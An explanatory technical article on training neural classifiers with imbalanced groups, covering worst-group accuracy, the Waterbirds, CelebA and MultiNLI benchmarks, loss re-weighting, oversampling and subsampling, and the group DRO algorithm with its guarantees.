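# Loss re-weighting, group DRO and optimizer choice for training on imbalanced groups

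## What goes wrong when one group dominates the training data?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible label. What it returns depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training means finding good values for them from labeled examples. A loss function scores each example by how far the output is from the correct label. The usual choice for classification, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that label. Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all $n$ training examples as small as possible:

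$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, $f$ the network and $\ell$ the loss. This procedure is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). An optimizer is the algorithm that carries out the minimization. At every step it computes the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss changes with each parameter, and uses it to adjust the parameters slightly. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the simplest optimizer in common use, Adam has long been the standard one for language models, and Muon is newer and works on whole weight matrices.

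The training loss averages over all examples equally, so each group's weight is proportional to its size. If one group makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, the loss is 0.95 times the large group's average loss plus 0.05 times the small group's. A drop of 0.01 in the large group's loss therefore offsets a rise of 0.19 in the small group's. Average accuracy weights the groups the same way. A model that classifies 99% of the large group and 40% of the small group correctly has an average accuracy of about 96%, slightly higher than that of a model that is 95% accurate on both.

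Two other measures show the difference. Worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on whichever group the model does worst on, is 40% for the first model and 95% for the second. Group-balanced accuracy, the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, is 69.5% for the first and 95% for the second. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this second measure "adjusted accuracy", and *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) calls it "equal-group accuracy". Class-balanced accuracy averages over labels instead of groups, so it can hide poor accuracy on a group within a label. Worst-group accuracy can also miss problems. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models and found that raising worst-group accuracy can lower other measures, such as worst-case precision (precision is the share of a model's predictions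 of a label that are correct).

### Rare classes, heavy tails and rare combinations

Imbalance takes several forms, which cause different kinds of harm. The simplest is a dataset in which some labels are rare. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) built one from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by keeping 5,000 images in each of five classes and 250 in each of the other five. The rare classes make up less than 5% of the images, so a model can perform poorly on them without raising the average loss much.

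Language data has a heavy tail instead. A language model predicts the next word or word fragment, so each vocabulary item is a class, and word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the $k$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. If a vocabulary of 100,000 words followed the law exactly, the word at rank 10,000 would appear about once in 120,000 words of text, but all the words outside the 100 most common would together make up about 57% of the text. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, contrast this with a two-class problem split 99 to 1. Slow progress on the rare class in that problem affects only 1% of the data, whereas the rare classes in a heavy tail together make up enough of the data to slow the decrease in average loss.

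A network can fail on rare combinations of label and attribute even when the labels are perfectly balanced. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the network can do well in training by separating green landscapes from beige ones, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. The animal's shape is a core feature, one that determines the label. The landscape is a spurious feature, one that matches the label in most training examples but may not do so elsewhere. The groups are the four pairings of animal and landscape, and the minority groups are cows on sand and camels on grass.

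Yang and colleagues separate these effects with Bayes' theorem. They treat an input as a set of core features $x_{\text{core}}$ plus an attribute $a$, such as the landscape, and write the probability of a label as

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

Class imbalance enters through $P(y)$, the share of the data with that label. A spurious feature enters through the middle factor, which is large when the attribute is more common with this label than in the data overall. The same factor covers attribute imbalance, where an attribute is rare in the training data but not tied to any particular label. Real datasets usually combine these problems.

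### The benchmark datasets

Most experiments on group imbalance use the same few datasets, and Holstege and colleagues still used the three below in September 2026. The division into groups comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), which also introduced Waterbirds.

| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Training examples | Largest group | Smallest group |
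|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | landbirds on land: 3,498 (73.0%) | waterbirds on land: 56 (1.2%) |
| CelebA | blond or not blond | male or female | 162,770 | non-blond women: 71,629 (44.0%) | blond men: 1,387 (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | contradiction, entailment or neutral | negation word or none | 206,175 | entailment, no negation: 67,376 (32.7%) | entailment with negation: 1,521 (0.7%) |

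Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes from another, using oceans and lakes for water and bamboo and broadleaf forest for land. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each kind is split evenly between backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise have too few images to measure accuracy reliably. Because of this even split, the average test accuracies reported for Waterbirds usually weight each group by its share of the training set, and tuning is easier than it would be in practice, where the validation data would be as skewed as the training data. The dataset also contains some wrong labels, as LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, but most studies use the uncorrected version.

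CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to recognize blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second sentence of a pair contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". These words occur in only about 7% of the pairs, but 76% of those pairs are contradictions. Sagawa and colleagues treat negation as a spurious feature, while Yang and colleagues list the dataset under attribute imbalance alone.

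Colored-MNIST is artificial and small enough to study closely. It is built from MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and the task is to tell whether the digit is below 5. Each image is colored red or green, and the color usually matches the label. In the original version, Arjovsky and colleagues flip a quarter of the labels at random, so the color predicts the label better than the digit does, and they reverse the link between color and label at test time. To compare optimizers, Vasudeva and colleagues use a variant in which the background color agrees with the label in 99% of the training images. They test separately on images with the usual pairing of digit and color and on images with the opposite pairing.

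### Why class weights can miss the rare group

Multiplying the loss of each rare class by a larger weight does little to reduce a model's reliance on spurious features. Every example in a group has the same label, so each group lies within one class. A class weight therefore multiplies the loss of every group in that class by the same number, which leaves the imbalance between those groups unchanged.

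Balancing the classes can leave the groups within each class as imbalanced as before. The Waterbirds training set has 3,682 landbirds, 3,498 of them on land and 184 on water, and 1,113 waterbirds, 1,057 on water and 56 on land. Balancing the classes requires a weight of 3.31 on every waterbird, so the 1,057 waterbirds on water count like 3,497 images and the 56 on land like 185. The background still agrees with the label in 95% of the weighted data, as it did before weighting. A network that used only the background would therefore be as accurate on the weighted training set as on the original one. Class weights have even less effect on MultiNLI because each label already covers about a third of the data, so all the weights are close to 1.

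Balancing the classes by deleting data can lower worst-group accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues found this on Waterbirds, where cutting the landbirds down to the number of waterbirds also shrinks the already small group of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. The same procedure helped on CelebA, where the only small group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class. Deletion therefore removes none of its examples, and its share of the data grows.

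How much class balancing helps therefore depends on how much of the problem comes from class imbalance. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared ERM with training on batches that contain each class equally often. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy by less than one point on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and by about three on CelebA, all within the spread between repeated runs. The gain was six points on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled toxic or not, where one class is almost eight times as large as the other.

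### Slow fitting and poor generalization

A model may do badly on a minority group at test time because it did not learn the group's training examples, or because what it learned from them does not generalize to new examples. Test accuracy alone does not show which failure occurred. The two need different remedies, so any comparison of loss weights with optimizers has to distinguish between them.

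Slow fitting is visible in the training loss. Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 language model on Wikipedia text, sorted the vocabulary by frequency, and split it into ten bands that each covered about a tenth of the data. SGD reduced the training loss on the common words but barely reduced it on the rarest bands, while Adam reduced it on all ten. A model whose training loss is still high on rare classes can still benefit from longer training, a larger weight on those classes, or an optimizer that fits them sooner.

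Poor generalization appears when training continues to interpolation, the point at which the network fits every training example and the training loss approaches zero. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks this way with ERM, and worst-group training accuracy was at least 99.9% on all three benchmarks. On the test set, worst-group accuracy was only 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. More training cannot help much, because the minority's training loss is already near zero.

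A network can fit the minority in its training data and still misclassify new minority points. Holstege and colleagues show how this happens in a logistic regression trained on 1,000 artificial points with balanced labels. Each point has one core coordinate, one spurious coordinate and many coordinates that are pure noise. The core coordinate separates the classes almost perfectly. The spurious one matches the label for 90% of the points, but its values are five times as large, so a small coefficient on it can change the prediction a lot. When a linear rule can separate the data, gradient descent tends toward the separating rule with the smallest coefficients. ERM therefore uses the spurious coordinate to classify the majority and fits the remaining 10% through the noise, because with enough random coordinates, some combination of them will happen to give the right answer for those points.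 New points have different noise, so the memorized combination doesn't help, and the spurious coordinate determines the prediction, which is wrong for the minority.

Idrissi and colleagues found the same behavior in a similar toy problem, where ERM learned a different rule even though one based on the core feature alone would err about once in a hundred billion cases. Extra capacity can make this worse. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) report in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that enlarging a network well past the point of zero training error can raise the error on minority groups while average error goes down.

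Checking accuracy on the minority's own training examples distinguishes the two failures, and one dataset can show both at different times. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM on Waterbirds after one pass through the data, the network correctly classified only 7.1% of the training examples in its worst group. After 300 passes it classified all of them correctly but still failed on many of the group's test images. So an optimizer that does better on the minority early in training may only have reached the same flawed solution sooner, or it may have learned the core feature that other optimizers missed. Training loss doesn't distinguish these cases. Kunstner and colleagues set out to explain training loss, so their results bear directly on slow fitting, but only indirectly on whether a rare group fares better on new data.

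## How does re-weighting the loss work, and which weights should be used?

The most direct remedy for a loss that the majority dominates is to multiply each example's loss by a weight that depends on its group. Suppose group $g$ makes up a share $\pi_g$ of the training data and has average loss $L_g$. The weighted training loss is then a sum over groups:

$$L_w = \sum_g w_g \, \pi_g \, L_g$$

In ERM every weight is 1. Setting $w_g = 1/\pi_g$ instead cancels each group's share $\pi_g$ and leaves the unweighted sum of the group losses, which is proportional to the average loss in a population where all groups are equally common. When the groups are classes and the loss is cross-entropy, the re-weighted loss is called weighted cross-entropy. Each example contributes $-w_y \log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label $y$.

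The same idea is much older in statistics, where importance weighting means estimating an average over one population from a sample of another. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, state the identity behind it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{train}}(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

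If the two populations differ only in how common the groups are, the ratio depends only on the group. For a target population with $G$ equally common groups, it equals $1/(G\pi_g)$. The identity requires training data from every group in the target population, since no weight can make up for a group with no examples. It holds in expectation, so a small sample can still give a poor estimate.

Take two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the data. The balanced weights are $1/(2 \times 0.9) = 0.56$ and $1/(2 \times 0.1) = 5$, so each minority example counts nine times as much as a majority example. The gradient is a sum of the same form, $\sum_g w_g \pi_g \nabla L_g$:

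| | Majority (90%) | Minority (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight per example in ERM | 1 | 1 |
| Share of the gradient in ERM | 90% | 10% |
| Weight per example after balancing | 0.56 | 5 |
| Share of the gradient after balancing | 50% | 50% |

These shares assume that the two groups' average gradients are equally long, but a group's gradient shrinks during training as the network fits that group. Once the majority's average gradient is a tenth as long as the minority's, the minority already supplies 53% of the ERM gradient, and balancing raises its share to 91%.

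Weights also change which label the network should predict. Suppose 20% of the inputs of a certain kind belong to the rare class. A network that fits the ERM loss well gives those inputs a 20% probability of being rare. With the weights above, each rare example counts nine times as much, so the odds go from 1:4 to 9:4 and the probability rises to 69%. The network now predicts the rare class for all of these inputs and is wrong on 80% of them. This is the right choice if the classes are equally common in the population. If real inputs keep the 90/10 split, it lowers average accuracy, and the network's probabilities no longer match real frequencies.

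Re-weighting can also harm a minority group. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) reports simulations with two groups, one of which had a higher rate of the event the model should detect. Re-weighting made the model treat the groups more alike, but the share of real events it missed in the higher-rate group rose by 6.1 percentage points when that group was the minority and by 2.0 points when it was the majority.

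### Weighting, oversampling and subsampling

Groups can also be balanced by resampling the data. Oversampling draws examples from small groups more often, so that each batch contains, on average, the same number of examples from every group. Subsampling deletes examples from the larger groups, usually once before training, until every group is the size of the smallest. The names vary between papers. Idrissi and colleagues use "reweighting" to mean a change in sampling probabilities, and Sagawa and colleagues implemented their "upweighting" baseline by drawing from each group with equal probability. Much of the published evidence on re-weighting therefore comes from experiments with oversampling.

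Weighting and oversampling have the same expected gradient. In the 90/10 example, weighting draws a minority example with probability 0.1 and multiplies its gradient by 5, while oversampling draws one with probability 0.5 and leaves its gradient unchanged. Both methods multiply the minority's average gradient by 0.5 in the expected gradient.

Weighting and oversampling differ in how much the gradient varies from batch to batch. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so 69% of random batches of 32 images contain none of them. When one appears, the balanced weight multiplies its gradient by 21. Oversampling puts about eight of these images into each batch, each with a weight of 1. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the gradient from weighting always varies at least as much as the gradient from oversampling, and that the gap widens as the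 correction gets stronger. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) and *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) had already argued that this makes oversampling more stable.

Li and colleagues compared loss weighting with oversampling in machine translation. They trained a model on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian pairs, and measured how much the length of the gradient varied between batches. The variance was 2.25 with weighting and 0.62 with oversampling. Oversampling also lowered the Romanian validation loss sooner, although both methods reached the same loss after enough steps.

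Oversampling sped up learning, but in a second experiment, with French as the large language, strong oversampling made the model overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French. Li and colleagues propose oversampling heavily at first and then returning to the natural proportions. On eight languages, this raised the low-resource languages' score by 3.1 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, compared with using natural proportions throughout. The high-resource languages lost 0.2 points.

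Subsampling can work well even though, unlike re-weighting, it discards data. Balancing the four Waterbirds groups this way keeps 56 images from each, or 224 out of 4,795, and balancing CelebA keeps about 3% of the images.

One difference between deleting majority images and weighting the loss is that deletion removes the shortcut. In the 224 remaining images, the background does not predict the label, so a network can no longer fit most of the data by using the background and then memorize the exceptions. Weights give the groups the same balance in the loss, but all the majority images stay in the training set, and a network that fits every example can end up with the same solution whatever the weights are.

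Outliers are another reason. Some classifiers place the boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the classes, so only the examples nearest the boundary determine where it goes. A large group has more extreme examples than a small one because it has more examples overall, and these extreme examples push the boundary toward the small group. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves for such a classifier that cutting the groups to equal size can lower the worst group's error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing robustness to changes in data sources, still relies on this result to explain why deletion helps.

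### How strong should the weights be?

Inverse-frequency weights are the natural choice for imitating a balanced population, but they can be too strong in practice. If a class has only three examples, a very large weight on them mostly makes the network memorize those three. A common compromise is to weight each class by the inverse square root of its size. Language model training often applies a similar correction by sampling each language in proportion to the square root of its size. This gives the same expected gradient, up to a constant, as inverse-square-root weights.

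Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, derive an adjustable compromise from the idea that examples overlap. They suppose that a class contains $N$ distinct prototypes and that each new example either shows a new one or repeats an old one. If the first $n-1$ examples cover $E_{n-1}$ prototypes on average, the next is a repeat with probability $E_{n-1}/N$. The expected number covered therefore follows

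$$E_n = 1 + \beta E_{n-1} = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Cui and colleagues call $E_n$ the effective number of samples and weight each class by $1/E_n$. With $\beta = 0$ all classes get the same weight, and as $\beta$ approaches 1 the weights approach inverse frequency. Since nobody knows $N$ for a real class, they use a single $\beta$ for the whole dataset and tune it. For $\beta = 0.999$, a class of 5,000 examples has an effective number of about 993 and a class of 50 has about 49, so the weights differ about 20-fold:

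| Rule | Weight of a 50-example class relative to a 5,000-example class |
|---|---|
| Inverse frequency | 100 |
| Effective number, β = 0.9999 | 79 |
| Effective number, β = 0.999 | 20 |
| Inverse square root | 10 |
| Effective number, β = 0.99 | 2.5 |

The best strength of re-weighting depended on the dataset. Cui and colleagues removed different fractions of the training images from each class of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then tested the trained networks on balanced data. On CIFAR-10, with the largest class 100 times the size of the smallest, the best class-balanced loss lowered the error from 29.6% to 25.4%. It used a $\beta$ of 0.9999, which gives weights close to inverse frequency. On CIFAR-100 with a 200-fold imbalance, where the smallest classes have only two or three images, the same $\beta$ raised the error from 65.2% to 74.5%, while a $\beta$ of 0.9 lowered it slightly, to 64.3%.

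Holstege and colleagues explain why weaker weights can be better even when the target population is perfectly balanced. Strong weights make the fitted model depend heavily on a few minority examples, so it would change a lot with a different sample. They work this out for a linear regression in which two groups have different intercepts. Let $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{test}}$ be the minority's share in the training data and in the target population. The share that the weights should give the minority in the training loss is then approximately

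$$p^* = \frac{p_{\text{test}} + \eta \, p_{\text{train}}}{1+\eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\sigma^2 (d+1)}{n\,(a_1-a_0)^2\, p_{\text{train}}(1-p_{\text{train}})}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $d$ the number of features, $n$ the number of examples and $a_1 - a_0$ the difference between the intercepts. For a 90/10 split with nine features, noise variance 1 and an intercept difference of 1, inverse-frequency weighting gives a minority example 9 times the weight of a majority one. The formula gives it 7.7 times the weight with 1,000 examples and 5 times with 200.

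They then tuned the weights for five existing methods on three datasets, retraining only the last layer of each network. Tuning significantly improved (at the 10% level) the measure it targeted in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and dataset, but only five gained more than one point. The gains were larger on Waterbirds, which has the smallest groups.

A different goal can call for stronger weights. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, also study last-layer retraining but minimize the error of the worse of two classes. For classes with bell-shaped distributions and a squared loss, they find that the best relative weight on the minority class is

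$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}$$

where $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the shares of the minority and majority and $\delta$ is the number of features divided by the number of examples. The first term is the usual inverse-frequency ratio. With a 90/10 split and one feature for every ten examples, the best weight is 17 instead of 9. The formula applies only while there are fewer features than twice the number of minority examples. Beyond that point no finite weight makes the two error rates equal.

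These results are compatible, because a model can have a low average loss over two groups and still do much worse on one of them. Both formulas approach inverse frequency as the number of examples grows. Inverse frequency is therefore a reasonable starting point, but with small groups the strength of the weighting needs to be tuned on validation data, using the measure that matters for the application.

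Focal loss weights examples by difficulty instead of frequency. It multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1-p_y)^\gamma$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. With $\gamma = 2$, an example with $p_y = 0.9$ gets a weight of 0.01 and one with $p_y = 0.5$ gets 0.25. The weights need no group labels and change during training. Rare examples often get large weights because the network fits them poorly, but so do mislabeled ones. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 100-fold imbalance, focal loss alone had a best error of 29.6%, the same as ordinary cross-entropy.

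### What balancing achieved on the benchmarks

Idrissi and colleagues showed in 2021 how strong simple balancing can be. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on four datasets, tried 50 random hyperparameter settings for each method, and ran each setting five times. They chose the setting and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The resulting worst-group test accuracies, in percent, were:

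| Training method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Oversampling classes | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Subsampling classes | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| Oversampling groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

Balancing the groups beat ERM on every dataset and roughly matched group DRO on all but MultiNLI. The best average on Waterbirds came from training on only 224 images. But tuning accounts for part of the success, since ERM itself reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues measured after training to interpolation.

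When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy, averaged over the datasets, fell by 12 points with oversampling and by 1.5 points with subsampling. The number of times the network sees each image may explain why early stopping matters so much. In one epoch of group-balanced sampling on CelebA, the network sees each blond man about 29 times but only about 43% of the non-blond women. Oversampling for a short time thus resembles subsampling, as Idrissi and colleagues point out. With longer training, the network sees nearly all of the majority and has many more chances to memorize the minority.

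In 2024 LaBonte and colleagues found the same weakness in class balancing under standard settings. They fine-tuned networks without early stopping until the training loss was close to zero, which took about three times as many steps as usual on CelebA. With both class weights and class oversampling, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during training and ended no higher than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the minority group within the smaller class, such as blond men. Oversampling shows the network their few images far more often, and class weights make each image count far more in the loss. Well-timed early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse, which is consistent with the good results Idrissi and colleagues got with careful tuning.

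LaBonte and colleagues also tried a mixture that deletes part of the larger class, then oversamples the smaller one until the classes are balanced. This was the best form of class balancing on Waterbirds, with 81.1% worst-group accuracy, and on CivilComments, with 77.6%. On CelebA, subsampling alone did best, at 74.1%. The method needs no group labels in training, and choosing the mixture by worst-class accuracy gave the same choices as using group labels.

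Later work supports the finding that balance improves worst-group accuracy. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why retraining a network's last layer on held-out data helps minority groups even when those data look imbalanced. Retraining improved greatly on ERM when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, but did not improve on it when the two sets had the same group proportions. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that the geometry of the network's features was responsible.

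The preference for deleting data has less support. Stromberg and colleagues show that in last-layer retraining, with fewer features than examples, the best weight gives a lower worst-class error than subsampling. With a 90/10 split, subsampling discards 80% of the examples, which leaves five times as many features per example and makes the fit noisier. Their proof covers only a simplified setting in which each class has a bell-shaped distribution. Subsampling therefore most clearly helps when the whole network trains long enough to fit every example, while weighting makes better use of scarce data when only a small last layer is trained.

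## How does group distributionally robust optimization work?

Fixed weights depend on a choice made before training, usually based on group size, and size is only a rough guide to which group will have the highest loss. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) changes the weights during training according to each group's current loss. It aims for a low loss on the worst group instead of a low weighted average. The method is a special case of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the worst expected loss over a whole set of possible test distributions:

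$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\right]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, and $\sup$ means the largest value over the set $\mathcal{Q}$. This set, called the uncertainty set, contains every test distribution the model should handle. If it contains only the training distribution, DRO is the same as ERM.

### From arbitrary shifts to mixtures of groups

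A common uncertainty set contains every distribution within some distance of the training distribution, as Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*. Another contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the training data. Such broad sets protect against many shifts, but they include test distributions that would never occur.

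*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with a toy corpus of six sentences, one of them ungrammatical and very rare. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the worst subpopulation is whichever sentence has the lowest probability under the model. The only way to lower the worst loss is then to give all six sentences, even the ungrammatical one, the same probability. In a real corpus, the worst subpopulation would be the strangest sentences from every topic.

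Group DRO avoids this by allowing only mixtures of known groups. If $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$ and there are $m$ groups, the uncertainty set is

$$\mathcal{Q} = \left\{ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_{g=1}^m q_g = 1 \right\}$$

For Waterbirds, this set covers test data with the four pairings of bird and background in any proportions, as long as the images within each pairing resemble the training images.

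The restriction also makes the problem much simpler. The expected loss on a mixture is $\sum_g q_g L_g$, a weighted average of the group losses. No average exceeds its largest term, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. With group losses of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, for instance, every mixture has a loss between 0.2 and 2.0, and the third group alone reaches 2.0. The objective therefore becomes

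$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

Group sizes do not appear in this formula. Training requires a group label for every example, but prediction requires none.

### The algorithm, step by step

One could look up the worst group at every step and train only on that. The algorithm of Oren and colleagues did something close to this, giving the most weight to the topics with the highest average loss so far. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings and changed the weights gradually instead. Their algorithm starts with equal weights $q_g = 1/m$ and repeats four steps:

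1. Pick a group $g$ uniformly at random, then pick a random example $(x,y)$ from it.
2. Compute the example's loss $\ell$ and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the parameters with the weighted gradient: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the weights and the parameters change. The table shows six updates for three groups, A, B and C, with $\eta_q = 0.5$. The losses are made up, and $\eta_q$ is large so that the changes are easy to see.

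| Update | Group drawn | Loss | Factor | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | A | 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | C | 2.0 | 2.72 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 3 | B | 0.8 | 1.49 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 4 | C | 1.6 | 2.23 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| 5 | A | 0.3 | 1.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| 6 | B | 0.7 | 1.42 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.64 |

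The algorithm multiplies the gradient of an example from C by 0.70 in update 4 and the gradient of an example from A by 0.15 in update 5. If the weights stayed at one third, this would be the same as oversampling the groups equally.

After any number of updates, a group's weight is proportional to $\exp(\eta_q S_g)$, where $S_g$ is the sum of all the losses recorded for that group. In the table, these sums are 0.5 for A, 1.5 for B and 3.6 for C. Because the sums cover the whole history of training, C keeps a large weight for a while after its loss has come down. Its weight shrinks relative to another group's only while its loss is lower than that group's. The weights can settle only when all groups that keep a substantial weight have the same loss. If a group's loss stays below that shared value, its weight fades toward zero.

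In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use batches of examples and add momentum to the parameter updates. With the extra bookkeeping, training takes less than 5% longer than ordinary SGD.

### How quickly the worst-group loss falls

Sagawa and colleagues prove a bound for the average $\bar\theta$ of the parameters over all $T$ steps. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the worst-group loss at $\bar\theta$ minus the lowest worst-group loss that any parameters can reach. Then

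$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \le 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\left(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log m\right)}{T}}$$

The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters, which roughly means that its graph is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys. It also assumes that the loss lies between 0 and $B_\ell$, that its gradients have norm at most $B_\nabla$, and that the parameters stay in a convex set where every point has norm at most $B_\Theta$. Neural networks violate the convexity assumption, so the bound is only a guide for them.

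Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $m^2 \log m/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $m$ is the number of groups. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many steps, as with ordinary SGD, but the number of examples also grows slightly faster than the square of the number of groups. One factor of $m$ comes from uniform sampling. Each step provides information about only one group, so the proof has to scale that information up by $m$ to make it correct on average, which also amplifies the noise.

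Zhang and colleagues remove one factor of $m$ from the bound on the number of examples, which makes it 64 times smaller with 64 groups, apart from constants. Their simplest method draws one example from every group at each step. After $T$ steps, the error is on the order of $\sqrt{\log m / T}$, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $m \log m/\varepsilon^2$ examples in total. They reach the same total with one example per step by treating the choice of group as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm must learn which option has the highest reward while trying only one at a time. Any method needs at least about $m/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so the bound can be improved by at most a factor of about $\log m$.

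These results assume that fresh examples from every group are always available. With imbalanced data, drawing equally from all groups would use up the smallest group and leave most of the largest one unused. Zhang and colleagues therefore also analyze a version that takes larger batches from larger groups. This version reduces the error faster on groups with more data instead of limiting every group to the smallest group's rate.

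### Can fixed weights reach the same solution?

With convex losses they can, but the right weights need not be the balanced ones. Take a model with a single parameter $\theta$ and two groups with losses

$$L_1(\theta) = \theta^2, \qquad L_2(\theta) = (\theta-1)^2 + 0.2$$

If group 2 has a share $q$ of the total weight, the weighted loss is lowest at $\theta = q$. When group 2 makes up 10% of the data, the three objectives give:

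| Objective | Weight of group 2 | Solution $\theta$ | Loss of group 1 | Loss of group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Balanced weights | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Group DRO | 60% | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Balancing removes most of the gap, but group 2 still has the higher loss. Group DRO raises group 2's weight until the losses are equal. Anyone who knew the 60% in advance could train with fixed weights and get the same answer.

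Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights exist if the loss is continuous and convex and the allowed parameters and test distributions form convex, compact sets. In that case the minimization over $\theta$ and the maximization over $q$ have a common solution $(\theta^*, q^*)$, and $\theta^*$ also minimizes the ordinary loss weighted by $q^*$. But $q^*$ depends on $\theta^*$, so finding the weights is as hard as solving the DRO problem.

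Without convexity, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and three important parameter values. At $\theta_1$ the model fits the first point well but has a loss of 1.0 on the second, and at $\theta_2$ the reverse is true. At a compromise $\theta^*$, the higher of the two losses is 0.6, so $\theta^*$ is the group DRO solution.

Suppose the well-fitted point has a loss of 0 and the compromise $\theta^*$ has a loss of 0.6 on both points. If the first point has weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, the weighted loss is $1-w$ at $\theta_1$, $w$ at $\theta_2$ and 0.6 at $\theta^*$. The smaller of $w$ and $1-w$ is at most 0.5, so for any choice of weights, minimizing the weighted loss leads to $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$, where the worst loss is 1.0, and never to $\theta^*$.

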